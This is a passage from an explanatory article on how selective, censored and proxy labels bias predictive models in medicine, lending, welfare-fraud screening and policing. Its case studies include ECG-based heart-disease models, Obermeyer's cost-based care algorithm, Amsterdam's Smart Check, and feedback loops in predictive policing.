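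The fraction *a*/*b* is the recording ratio again, and it changes with the ECG. When the ECG looks abnormal, doctors test nearly everyone, so *a* and *b* are almost equal and the ratio is close to 1. When it looks normal, they test few people unless something else worries them, so *b* is small and the ratio is large. Looking only at tested patients therefore raises the rate of hidden disease much more among those with normal ECGs than among those with abnormal ones.

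The ranking reverses when the extra hidden disease that selection adds among tested patients with normal tracings exceeds the extra visible disease among those with abnormal tracings. Schubert and colleagues simulated this process, and the simulation's settings imply the following numbers for 1,000 people with the most normal tracing and 1,000 with the most abnormal.

| | Most normal tracing | Most abnormal tracing |
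|---|---|---|
| Disease visible on the ECG | 34 | 239 |
| Hidden disease | 318 | 318 |
| People tested | 351 | 900 |
| Risk among all 1,000 | 35% | 56% |
| Risk among the tested | 75% | 56% |
| Risk among the untested | 14% | 56% |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly predicts greater risk for those with normal tracings. It will rank untested patients in the wrong order, because among them normal tracings indicate lower risk.

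In the simulation, such a model had an AUROC of 0.38 among the untested when doctors' testing was fully targeted and 70% of cases were hidden. The AUROC rose as testing became more random, passing 0.5 when testing was about 60% targeted. With fully targeted testing, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once hidden cases made up 35% to 40% of the total. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease was enough on its own to push it below 0.5.

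Weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested left the AUROC at 0.378 when the weights used only the ECG. The AUROC rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the clinical signal that had guided the doctors. Training the model without weights to predict only the visible part of the disease also gave 0.638, but the predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases.

Schubert and colleagues used 19,955 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, to find out whether the choice of label matters as much in real patients. All of the hospital's patients in the dataset had had their arteries examined, and doctors had recorded which type of acute coronary syndrome each patient had, if any. The researchers trained a separate model for each type and evaluated all of them on the American patients who had not been tested.

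Heart attacks caused by a blocked artery tend to show on an ECG. The model for these heart attacks had an AUROC of 0.709 for later cardiovascular events, and the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth of patients to 30.5% in the highest-scoring tenth. In unstable angina, blood flow falls without detectable damage to the heart muscle, and the ECG is often normal. The model for this condition had an AUROC of 0.310, and the event rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

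A single model for all types reached only 0.517, because the event rate was high at its lowest and highest scores and low in between. About 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in its training data were unstable angina, which happens to match the share of hidden cases in the simulation.

The main weakness of this evidence is that a cardiovascular event within 30 days is only a proxy for a missed acute coronary syndrome, since many missed cases never lead to an event and many events have other causes. For the three models in the first table, the outcome changed along with the patients, from a stent or bypass to an event or death, so the drop in AUROC doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The pattern did hold for deaths, and two of the three models also had AUROCs clearly below 0.5 for events accompanied by a blood-test sign of heart damage.

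The result for unstable angina may have another explanation. That model learned to separate patients with unstable angina from everyone else in the Chongqing data, including patients having heart attacks. It could therefore have learned to give low scores to tracings that show a heart attack, even though those patients go on to have more events. Consistent with this, its AUROC for events was 0.402, worse than chance, even among the catheterized American patients. The model for all types is better evidence because it counted heart attacks as positive cases and still did little better than chance among untested patients.

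Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a label that can be determined from the model's inputs, or adding inputs such as symptoms and blood tests. They expect a similar problem with mammograms. Some breast cancers usually show up as specks of calcium, while others can be invisible on the image and are biopsied for other reasons. A model trained on biopsy results would learn from a mixture of both kinds.

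### Loans that nobody made

Lenders have long worked on selective labels, because they know who repaid only among the applicants they approved. Their usual remedy is reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes as a family of techniques for assigning labels to rejected applicants. In one version, self-learning, a lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label some of the rejected ones, and trains again on the approved and newly labeled applicants.

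The problem is that those labels are inferred from the approved applicants. Suppose a bank approved 600 of 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 30 of the 600, or 5%, defaulted. If the bank assumes the same rate for the 400 it rejected, it adds 20 assumed defaults, and the retrained model still predicts 5%. If it instead gives each rejected applicant the most likely label, which is "repaid", the prediction drops to 3%.

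Perhaps loan officers rejected the 400 applicants because of something they noticed in the interview, and 15% of those applicants would have defaulted. The true rate for all 1,000 would then be 9%. The bank's records are the same whether the rejected applicants' rate is 5% or 15%, so no procedure that uses only those records can determine which rate is correct. Chen and colleagues note more generally that when outcomes are missing for unrecorded reasons, solving the problem typically requires additional information.

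When several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose assuming that the missing outcomes are negative. Relying on the decision-makers' judgement in this way is sensible if they are good at their job, but if they share a prejudice, the new labels will contain it too.

Reject inference is more likely to work when the bank's decisions depended only on recorded inputs. The applicants' files then at least show the kinds of people the model will have to make predictions about, and a simple model can take them into account. In experiments on a real credit dataset, Kozodoi's modified form of self-learning outperformed ordinary self-learning and earlier methods. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) later developed a further version in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, but concluded that reject inference is "a difficult problem with modest potential" to improve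 credit models.

They see more promise in correcting how lenders evaluate their models, and propose a Bayesian method for estimating how well a model will do on future applicants. Suppose a bank has always rejected people with a recent bankruptcy and is choosing between two models from outside vendors. One rates such people as very risky and the other rates them as safe. If the models otherwise agree, they will perform identically on the bank's past loans, because none of those loans went to anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

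A bank can also learn some of the missing outcomes by lending to people it would normally reject. Suppose it has turned down 4,000 applicants and then approves 400 of them by lottery. If 60 default, the default rate among rejected applicants is about 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Because the 400 were chosen at random, this estimate holds regardless of what the loan officers had noticed about the applicants. The bank can also use these loans to compare models fairly on people it would normally reject. However, 400 loans to ordinary customers would have led to only about 20 defaults. Chen and colleagues mention research on how to balance such losses against the value of what the decision-maker learns.

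### Recovery that treatment decisions hide

Hospitals can't decide by lottery who stays on life support. Many people revived after cardiac arrest arrive at hospital in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue treatment. If they withdraw it because the outlook seems poor, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one medical center. The outcome was clear for 1,068, of whom 726 (68%) recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. For the other 1,429, the withdrawal of treatment or another fatal event, such as multiple organ failure, made it impossible to know whether they could have recovered. The share of all patients who could have recovered is therefore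 between 29%, if none of the 1,429 could have, and 86%, if all of them could have.

Earlier researchers often recorded every patient in this uncertain group as not having recovered. A model trained on those labels mostly learns to predict when doctors tend to withdraw treatment. If doctors then rely on its predictions, they will withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths will seem to confirm the predictions.

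Shen and colleagues used a different source, earlier research in which three to five experts had read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. They trained some models only on patients with clear outcomes. They trained others on the uncertain patients too, using the experts' average estimates as targets for those patients. They measured accuracy for the clear cases with AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better).

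| Model | AUROC, clear cases | Brier score, clear cases | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models perform about equally well by AUROC, but the first predicts a high chance of recovery for many patients whose outcomes are uncertain, while the third predicts a very low chance for almost all of them. A hospital that compared the models in the usual way, on patients whose outcomes it knew, could choose either of these two without noticing the difference.

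The table also doesn't show that the models that agree with the experts are better. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.218 on the clear cases. Even the moderate version scores slightly worse than that, although it still ranks patients well. The heavily weighted model also lowered its predictions for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance of recovery, and differences around that level can influence whether a family continues treatment.

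Shen and colleagues emphasize that the experts' estimates are opinions about something that never happened. The experts may also share the beliefs of the doctors who withdrew treatment. If the profession is too pessimistic about some kinds of patient, a model could match the experts perfectly and be just as wrong about those patients.

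## Recorded outcomes that stand in for the real one

When researchers recorded every cardiac arrest patient with an uncertain outcome as not having recovered, they replaced missing labels with possibly false ones. Leaving those outcomes blank would at least have shown that they were unknown. In many files, a zero can mean either that a test came back negative or that nobody ordered one. Every case in such a file has a label, so a search for missing outcomes won't find the untested cases.

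A label like this is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the outcome they care about. A diagnosis code stands in for a disease, for example, and an arrest for a crime. Suppose a file contains no false diagnoses. A person then has a recorded disease only if they are sick and somebody detects it, so the recorded outcome equals the true outcome times detection, where each is 1 or 0. Averaging over everyone with inputs *x* gives

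recorded risk = true risk × P(detected | true, *x*)

The last term is the share of sick people with those inputs whose disease somebody found and wrote down.

If two groups of 1,000 people each have a true risk of 20%, but doctors detect 80% of the cases in the first group and 40% in the second, the recorded risks will be 16% and 8%. A model that learns these recorded risks perfectly will rate the second group as half as risky as the first. On new records with the same fault, its predictions will be perfectly calibrated and its AUROC will be 0.59, but its AUROC against the true outcomes will be 0.5. If a hospital then tests only people with a predicted risk above 10%, it will stop testing the second group, and its next set of records will contain none of that group's cases.

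Recording untested people as zeros leads to different errors than leaving their outcomes blank. Suppose detection differed only because doctors tested 80% of one group and 40% of the other, choosing at random within each. If the file left the untested people's outcomes blank, a model trained on the tested people would learn the correct 20% for both groups. Recording those outcomes as zeros instead would make the second group look safer.

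Doctors usually don't choose whom to test at random, though. Suppose they test 400 of the 1,000 people in a group and, because they spot illness well, include 160 of the 200 who are sick. The true risk is 20%, but a model trained only on the tested people estimates 40%, and one trained on everyone, counting the untested as healthy, estimates 16%.

### Untested patients labeled healthy

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examine the effect of counting untested patients as healthy when doctors test some groups more than others. They call the difference in testing rates disparate censorship. They reserve "undertesting" for a difference in testing between patients at equal risk, since doctors may have good reason to test a low-risk group less.

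Researchers record untested patients as negative because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else, and doctors often test only a small fraction of patients. For sepsis, untested patients are often negative by definition, as in the studies of Epic's second version.

Unequal testing doesn't always make a model work better for one group than another. If two groups have the same mix of inputs and the same risk at each input, a model that doesn't have group membership as an input will be equally accurate for both. In the example above, it would predict 12% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

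In Chang and colleagues' simulations, when the groups differed in their inputs, undertesting the higher-risk group opened a gap between the groups' AUROCs, and the gap widened as doctors missed more cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group left a gap of at most 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of its cases, because it had few cases to miss. But predictions can be far too low even when the AUROCs are equal.

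Gaps can also arise when the same symptoms mean different things in different groups, as they may for heart disease in women and men. Chang and colleagues prove that the gap disappears if, within each group, doctors prioritize patients for testing in order of true risk. The proofs assume that the inputs determine exactly who is sick and that doctors apply a sharp threshold, apart from a few random tests. The researchers expect these assumptions to hold only partly in practice.

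They also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors ordered seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often for Black patients. This comparison didn't match patients by risk, so it shows disparate censorship but doesn't prove undertesting.

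### Learning from labels that contain false zeros

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method for training on data that records untested people as negative. The data must also show who was tested, so that the developer can tell a real negative result from a filled-in one.

The method begins with two models. One estimates disease risk using only tested patients, and the other estimates each patient's chance of being tested from their inputs and group. The developer keeps the results of tested patients but replaces each untested patient's zero with the first model's predicted risk. The developer then retrains the first model on all patients and repeats the cycle until its predictions stabilize.

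A second penalty in the retraining step lowers the predictions for untested patients, most strongly where testing is common. If the current estimate for an untested patient is 20%, minimizing this penalty alone would lower the prediction to about 17% if doctors test 80% of similar patients, and to 19.7% if they test 10%. This counteracts the effect of the zeros, which make rarely tested patients look too safe compared with others.

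Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients, a quarter of whom were tested for the disease. One group had half the other's rate of disease but was twice as likely to be tested. Across many versions of the simulation, the median AUROC was 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as disease-free, 0.787 for the new method, and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. But the new method had a smaller typical difference between the groups and a better worst case (an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.623).

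They also used the records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true, then hid some of them to imitate different testing habits. In the comparison they highlight, the new method had a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained with no diagnoses hidden. Three of the eight other methods had smaller differences between racial groups than the new method did, but one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

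These results depend on the inputs containing everything that affects both testing and disease. If doctors respond to something unrecorded, such as mottled skin, the first model's errors carry over to its guesses for untested patients. The method also learns nothing about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

### Health costs as a measure of need

A proxy can also be an entirely different quantity from the target. US health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

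The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the program. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors for consideration.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

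These findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In effect, cost captured only the need that led to spending, and that was a smaller share of total need for Black patients.

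The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the result as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not involve training on a different label.

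To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
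| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured less of the total spending. Doctors' judgement made much less difference, as 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers trained the algorithm to predict an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the choice of label caused most of the disparity, because the patients, inputs and training process stayed the same.

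The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a patient gets a diagnosis only by seeing a doctor. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so their records may be missing more conditions. If so, the new label still understated their needs, and a comparison based on recorded conditions would not show by how much.

Later work suggests that label choice matters elsewhere too. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of unexplained pain by Emma Pierson and others, which found that certain risk scales used as proxies for need can also disadvantage Black patients. They add that choosing a new label helps less with disparate censorship, where the label already describes the right disease but doctors look for it more in some patients than in others.

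Even a perfect measure of need may not identify the people a program would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that institutions should judge predictive systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes, because accurate predictions sometimes fail to improve people's lives.

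### Does a high correlation make a proxy safe?

Developers might defend cost as a label because it correlates well with need. Sicker people cost more on average, and in Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well. The manufacturer's choice was also partly defensible because one aim of the program was to save money, and cost is the actual outcome of interest to someone planning next year's budget.

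But a correlation describes the whole population, whereas the program selects only people with extreme scores. Suppose 12,000 of 100,000 patients belong to group B, and need follows the same bell curve in both groups. Cost tracks need perfectly within each group, but at any level of need, group B's costs are half a standard deviation lower. The overall correlation between cost and need is still about 0.99. The 3,000 neediest patients would include about 360 from group B, but the 3,000 most expensive would include only about 115.

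A low correlation can also be harmless. Suppose 20% of people have a disease and doctors detect a random 20% of those cases, regardless of the patients' inputs to the model. The recorded and true outcomes then have a correlation of only 0.41, but every recorded risk is one-fifth of the true risk, so a model with enough data will rank people correctly. In the earlier example, where doctors detected 80% of cases in one group and 40% in the other, the correlation is 0.74, but the ranking is wrong.

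A more useful check is to compare true outcomes across groups among people with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did using chronic conditions and blood tests. This requires a better measure of the true outcome than the proxy for at least some people. A developer who has only the proxy can calculate how well the model predicts it, but not whether the proxy misses more of the true outcome in some groups than in others.

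### The patients with asthma who seemed safer

Sometimes the recorded outcome is accurate, but treatment has changed it. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. They used records of 14,199 patients admitted to 78 US hospitals. A company had collected the data mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how sick their patients were (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*).

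One of the methods learned simple if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower risk in the data to hospitals usually sending such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

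That explanation started as expert judgement. In a talk for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that the team's doctors, when asked about the rule, thought it was probably a true pattern and that most such patients were probably admitted at once. Slides for another talk (Caruana, 2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which could also improve their chances.

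A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided against using it on patients because the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, so the network had surely learned it too, and nobody could inspect the network for similar patterns. Its accuracy didn't show that it was safe, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients.

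### Selection, confounding, or both?

The decision to send a patient home depends on their risk of dying at home, but the records contain deaths in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged this in an early paper from the project, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). One of their sets of rules classified 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 (1%) of those patients died. But all 1,521 had been treated in hospital. They wrote that using the rules to send people home requires assuming that such patients would not die more often at home.

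This is partly a selection problem, because the file includes only inpatients and so has no labels for the outcome "death if treated at home". Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model against another study that included outpatients.

But adding outpatients would not necessarily correct the asthma pattern. Suppose pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of others at home. In hospital, patients with asthma get intensive care and 5% die, while others get ordinary care and 8% die. Doctors send home 20 of 1,000 patients with asthma and 500 of 1,000 others, chosen at random.

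| Death rate | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone stayed at home | 20% | 10% |
| Among inpatients | 5% | 8% |
| Among all 2,000 patients | 5.3% | 9% |

Asthma would still seem to protect people if the file included everyone, so the reversal in this example comes from the treatment, not from a selection effect.

Asthma leads doctors to treat patients intensively, and the treatment prevents deaths. The link between asthma and survival is therefore a real effect of how hospitals respond to asthma, and it misleads only someone who plans to change that response. It is not confounding by treatment, because treatment doesn't cause asthma and so isn't a common cause of asthma and death.

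Confounding appears when a developer tries to fix the problem by comparing patients treated at home with those treated in hospital. In the example, 4 of the 20 asthma patients treated at home die, which gives the correct risk of 20%, though from very few people. Real doctors would probably send home the 20 who looked least ill, and perhaps only one would die. The estimated risk at home would then be 5%, the same as in intensive care, because how ill patients looked affected both where they were treated and whether they survived.

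The pneumonia project had no outcomes for patients treated at home, and collecting them would have introduced confounding unless the researchers also recorded the information doctors had used to decide whom to send home. A trial that sent patients with asthma home at random would avoid the confounding, but Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical.

They discuss several repairs, including removing asthma from the inputs, leaving out patients with asthma, and counting all of those patients as deaths during training. Removing the input is the simplest, but a model can still pick up much of the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. Counting the patients as deaths would make the model treat them as high risk, but its predictions would no longer estimate anyone's chance of dying.

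Caruana and colleagues prefer a model that people can read and edit. Theirs adds up a separate contribution from each input, plus a few from pairs of inputs, and shows each one as a graph. On the pneumonia data it had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern too, but an expert can delete that graph or redraw it to show a higher risk. The expert has to decide how much higher, because the data contain no estimate of asthma patients' risk without intensive care.

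The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and would edit those graphs too if further investigation confirmed it.

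## Enforcement records and models that choose the next investigations

The label in an enforcement record is often an official's opinion rather than an observed fact like a death in the pneumonia data, and it exists only because somebody had already singled the person out. If an agency trains a model on such records and then uses it to choose whom to investigate, the model's output also determines which labels the agency will have next year.

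### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to the city's investigators. They can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

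City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used an explainable boosting machine, which is much like the readable model that Caruana and colleagues preferred for pneumonia. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. A score above 0.56 marked an application as "investigation-worthy". According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee would then check the flag, another would investigate, and someone from the income department would make the decision.

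The most detailed analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests on its data for them. Some results differ from the city's earlier figures, and the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data.

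The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. In contrast, caseworkers' mistakes more often affected Dutch nationals and women.

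The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged about the same share of both groups, but it increased the disparity for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

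The reweighting also worsened another measure of fairness by widening the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Before the reweighting, that share was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how many of their members deserve investigation, developers generally cannot equalize every measure of fairness at once.

In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

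| | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men (little difference by nationality) |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at picking applications that deserved a closer look. In November 2023 the city official in charge ended the pilot, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers.

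### What a score of 0.56 meant

More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Suppose that was the only difference between the two, so that the worthy cases in the file were typical of all worthy cases, and the others typical of all others. This is selection on the outcome only, and the same recording ratio applies to everybody:

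recording ratio = (0.50 / 0.50) / (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 13.3

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the file. Dividing by 13.3 gives true odds of about 0.096, so an applicant right at the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only people whose true risk was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

The 7% is uncertain because it counts the people caseworkers found suspicious, and nobody investigated the other 93%. An advisory council that included welfare recipients estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. With that base rate, a score of 0.56 would mean a risk of only about 4%.

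This kind of selection would explain why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would probably also have increased the share of flags that were justified, as long as the model ranked applicants reasonably well.

### Why did the bias change direction?

A different base rate does not explain the reversal by nationality. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model give a rough estimate of how many applicants in the data deserved investigation. The Dutch applicants it wrongly flagged were 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of those who didn't deserve investigation. Dividing 13.7 by 25.9 gives 53% of Dutch applicants who didn't deserve investigation, so 47% did. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants (17.7% and 43.9%) gives 60% who did. These fairness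 figures therefore describe data with a far higher share of cases that deserved investigation than the city would see in daily use.

Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in such data. That would be 28% of the Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. If the same recording ratio of 13.3 applied to both groups, about 6% of Dutch applicants and 10% of non-Dutch applicants would merit investigation in daily use. The model would then wrongly flag 27% of all Dutch applicants and 33% of all non-Dutch applicants. The change in base rate alone should have revived the old bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found a bias against Dutch ones.

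The recording ratio may have differed between groups. If caseworkers sent Dutch and non-Dutch applicants to investigators for different reasons, the investigated cases would have represented each group differently, and weights that balanced the old data could overcorrect on new applications. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from earlier ones.

The labels are another possible cause of the pilot's bias. The city admitted that its staff's judgement of what was worth investigating was open to interpretation. A model trained on those judgements can learn the staff's errors as well as the applicants'. The pilot's bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers', but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

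Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a rate 22% higher than that for women would be about 24%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2 points, so it would be only weak evidence of a lasting bias. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the drop in performance is hard to attribute to any one cause.

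Rotterdam also had a welfare fraud model, and Lighthouse Reports found it biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city later suspended the system. Amsterdam tested its model, which was not clearly better than Rotterdam's, and the results gave the city a reason to stop after a few months.

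### How arrests can lead to more arrests

An arrest is a proxy label for a crime, but police can only arrest people they catch. If two districts have equal crime but police patrol one more heavily, a model trained on arrests will rate that district as riskier. If the police then send more patrols there, the next records will show a larger difference.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this feedback with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a district. Every day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to return to that district.

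Suppose districts A and B have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball for each. If the first patrol goes to A and discovers a crime, A's chance of getting the next patrol rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the next patrol also discovers a crime in A, the chance rises to 3/4. Over many days, A's share of patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In half of all runs, one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

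The urn exaggerates differences in crime rates. Suppose 60% of patrols in A and 40% of patrols in B discover a crime, and A currently gets 80 of every 100 patrols. Those 100 patrols will discover 48 crimes in A and 8 in B. A then gets 48 of the 56 new balls, or 86%, which raises its share of patrols above 80% and eventually to nearly 100%.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the discoveries. The police add a ball for a crime discovered in A only with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and for a crime discovered in B only with a probability equal to A's share. In the example, they keep 20% of the 48 discoveries in A (9.6 on average) and 80% of the 8 in B (6.4). A's share of the new balls is then 9.6 out of 16, or 60%, which matches its share of crime. The result is 60% for any current split of patrols, so the urn moves towards the true proportions.

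The correction stops working if B gets no patrols, because then there are no discoveries in B to keep. Crimes that residents report are another source of information, and they depend less on where police are. Ensign and colleagues found that without the correction, these reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it. The urn model also leaves out much of real policing. For example, its patrols don't deter crime, and their chance of discovering a crime depends only on the district.

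### Retraining on the cases a model selected

Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. For example, a lender's model can influence who later has a good credit record. Earlier work showed that, under certain conditions, a developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will reach a stable model, one that best fits the population it produces. That work assumed the developer sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when the developer sees outcomes only for people above a fixed score threshold.

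They prove that retraining can then lead to the worst of the possible models, even in a population that never changes. In their example, 90% of people are of one type, 10% are of another, and everyone would repay a loan. The model is so simple that raising its predicted chance of repayment for one type lowers it for the other. Trained on everyone's outcomes, the best it can do is predict 50% for both. But if the lender starts with even a slight preference for the smaller type, it lends only to them, and they all repay. Retraining on those loans pushes the model's prediction for the smaller type as high as it can go, and therefore its prediction for the other 90% as low as it can go. The lender then makes no loans to that 90%, so it never collects the data that would correct the model.

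Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to set limits on what the unobserved outcomes could have been and train for the worst case within those limits. Suppose applicants with a credit score of 600 repay 70% of the time, and the lender assumes that repayment rates among similar applicants differ by at most 10 percentage points for every 20-point difference in score. Rejected applicants with a score of 580 would then repay between 60% and 80% of the time. They prove that this procedure stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, but not that it converges.

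In a simulated lending market based on US credit scores, with 400 rounds of retraining, the method performed almost as well as one that saw every outcome. Simply adding data from earlier rounds barely helped, because those rounds had also left out rejected applicants. The method's weak point is its assumption about how quickly repayment can change between similar people, because the lender can't check it using only applicants above the threshold. The main experiments used the correct value, although a 50% error in either direction made little difference to performance. In another experiment, the researchers estimated the value from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

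*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), by the same researchers, shows that checking fairness only among accepted people can be meaningless. One common standard requires that qualified people in each group be equally likely to be accepted. Among people who were accepted, the acceptance rate is 100% for every group, so a lender could refuse most qualified applicants from one group and still pass.

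A lender might instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. For a comparison of how many people in each group would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

apparent gap = true gap + *r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀

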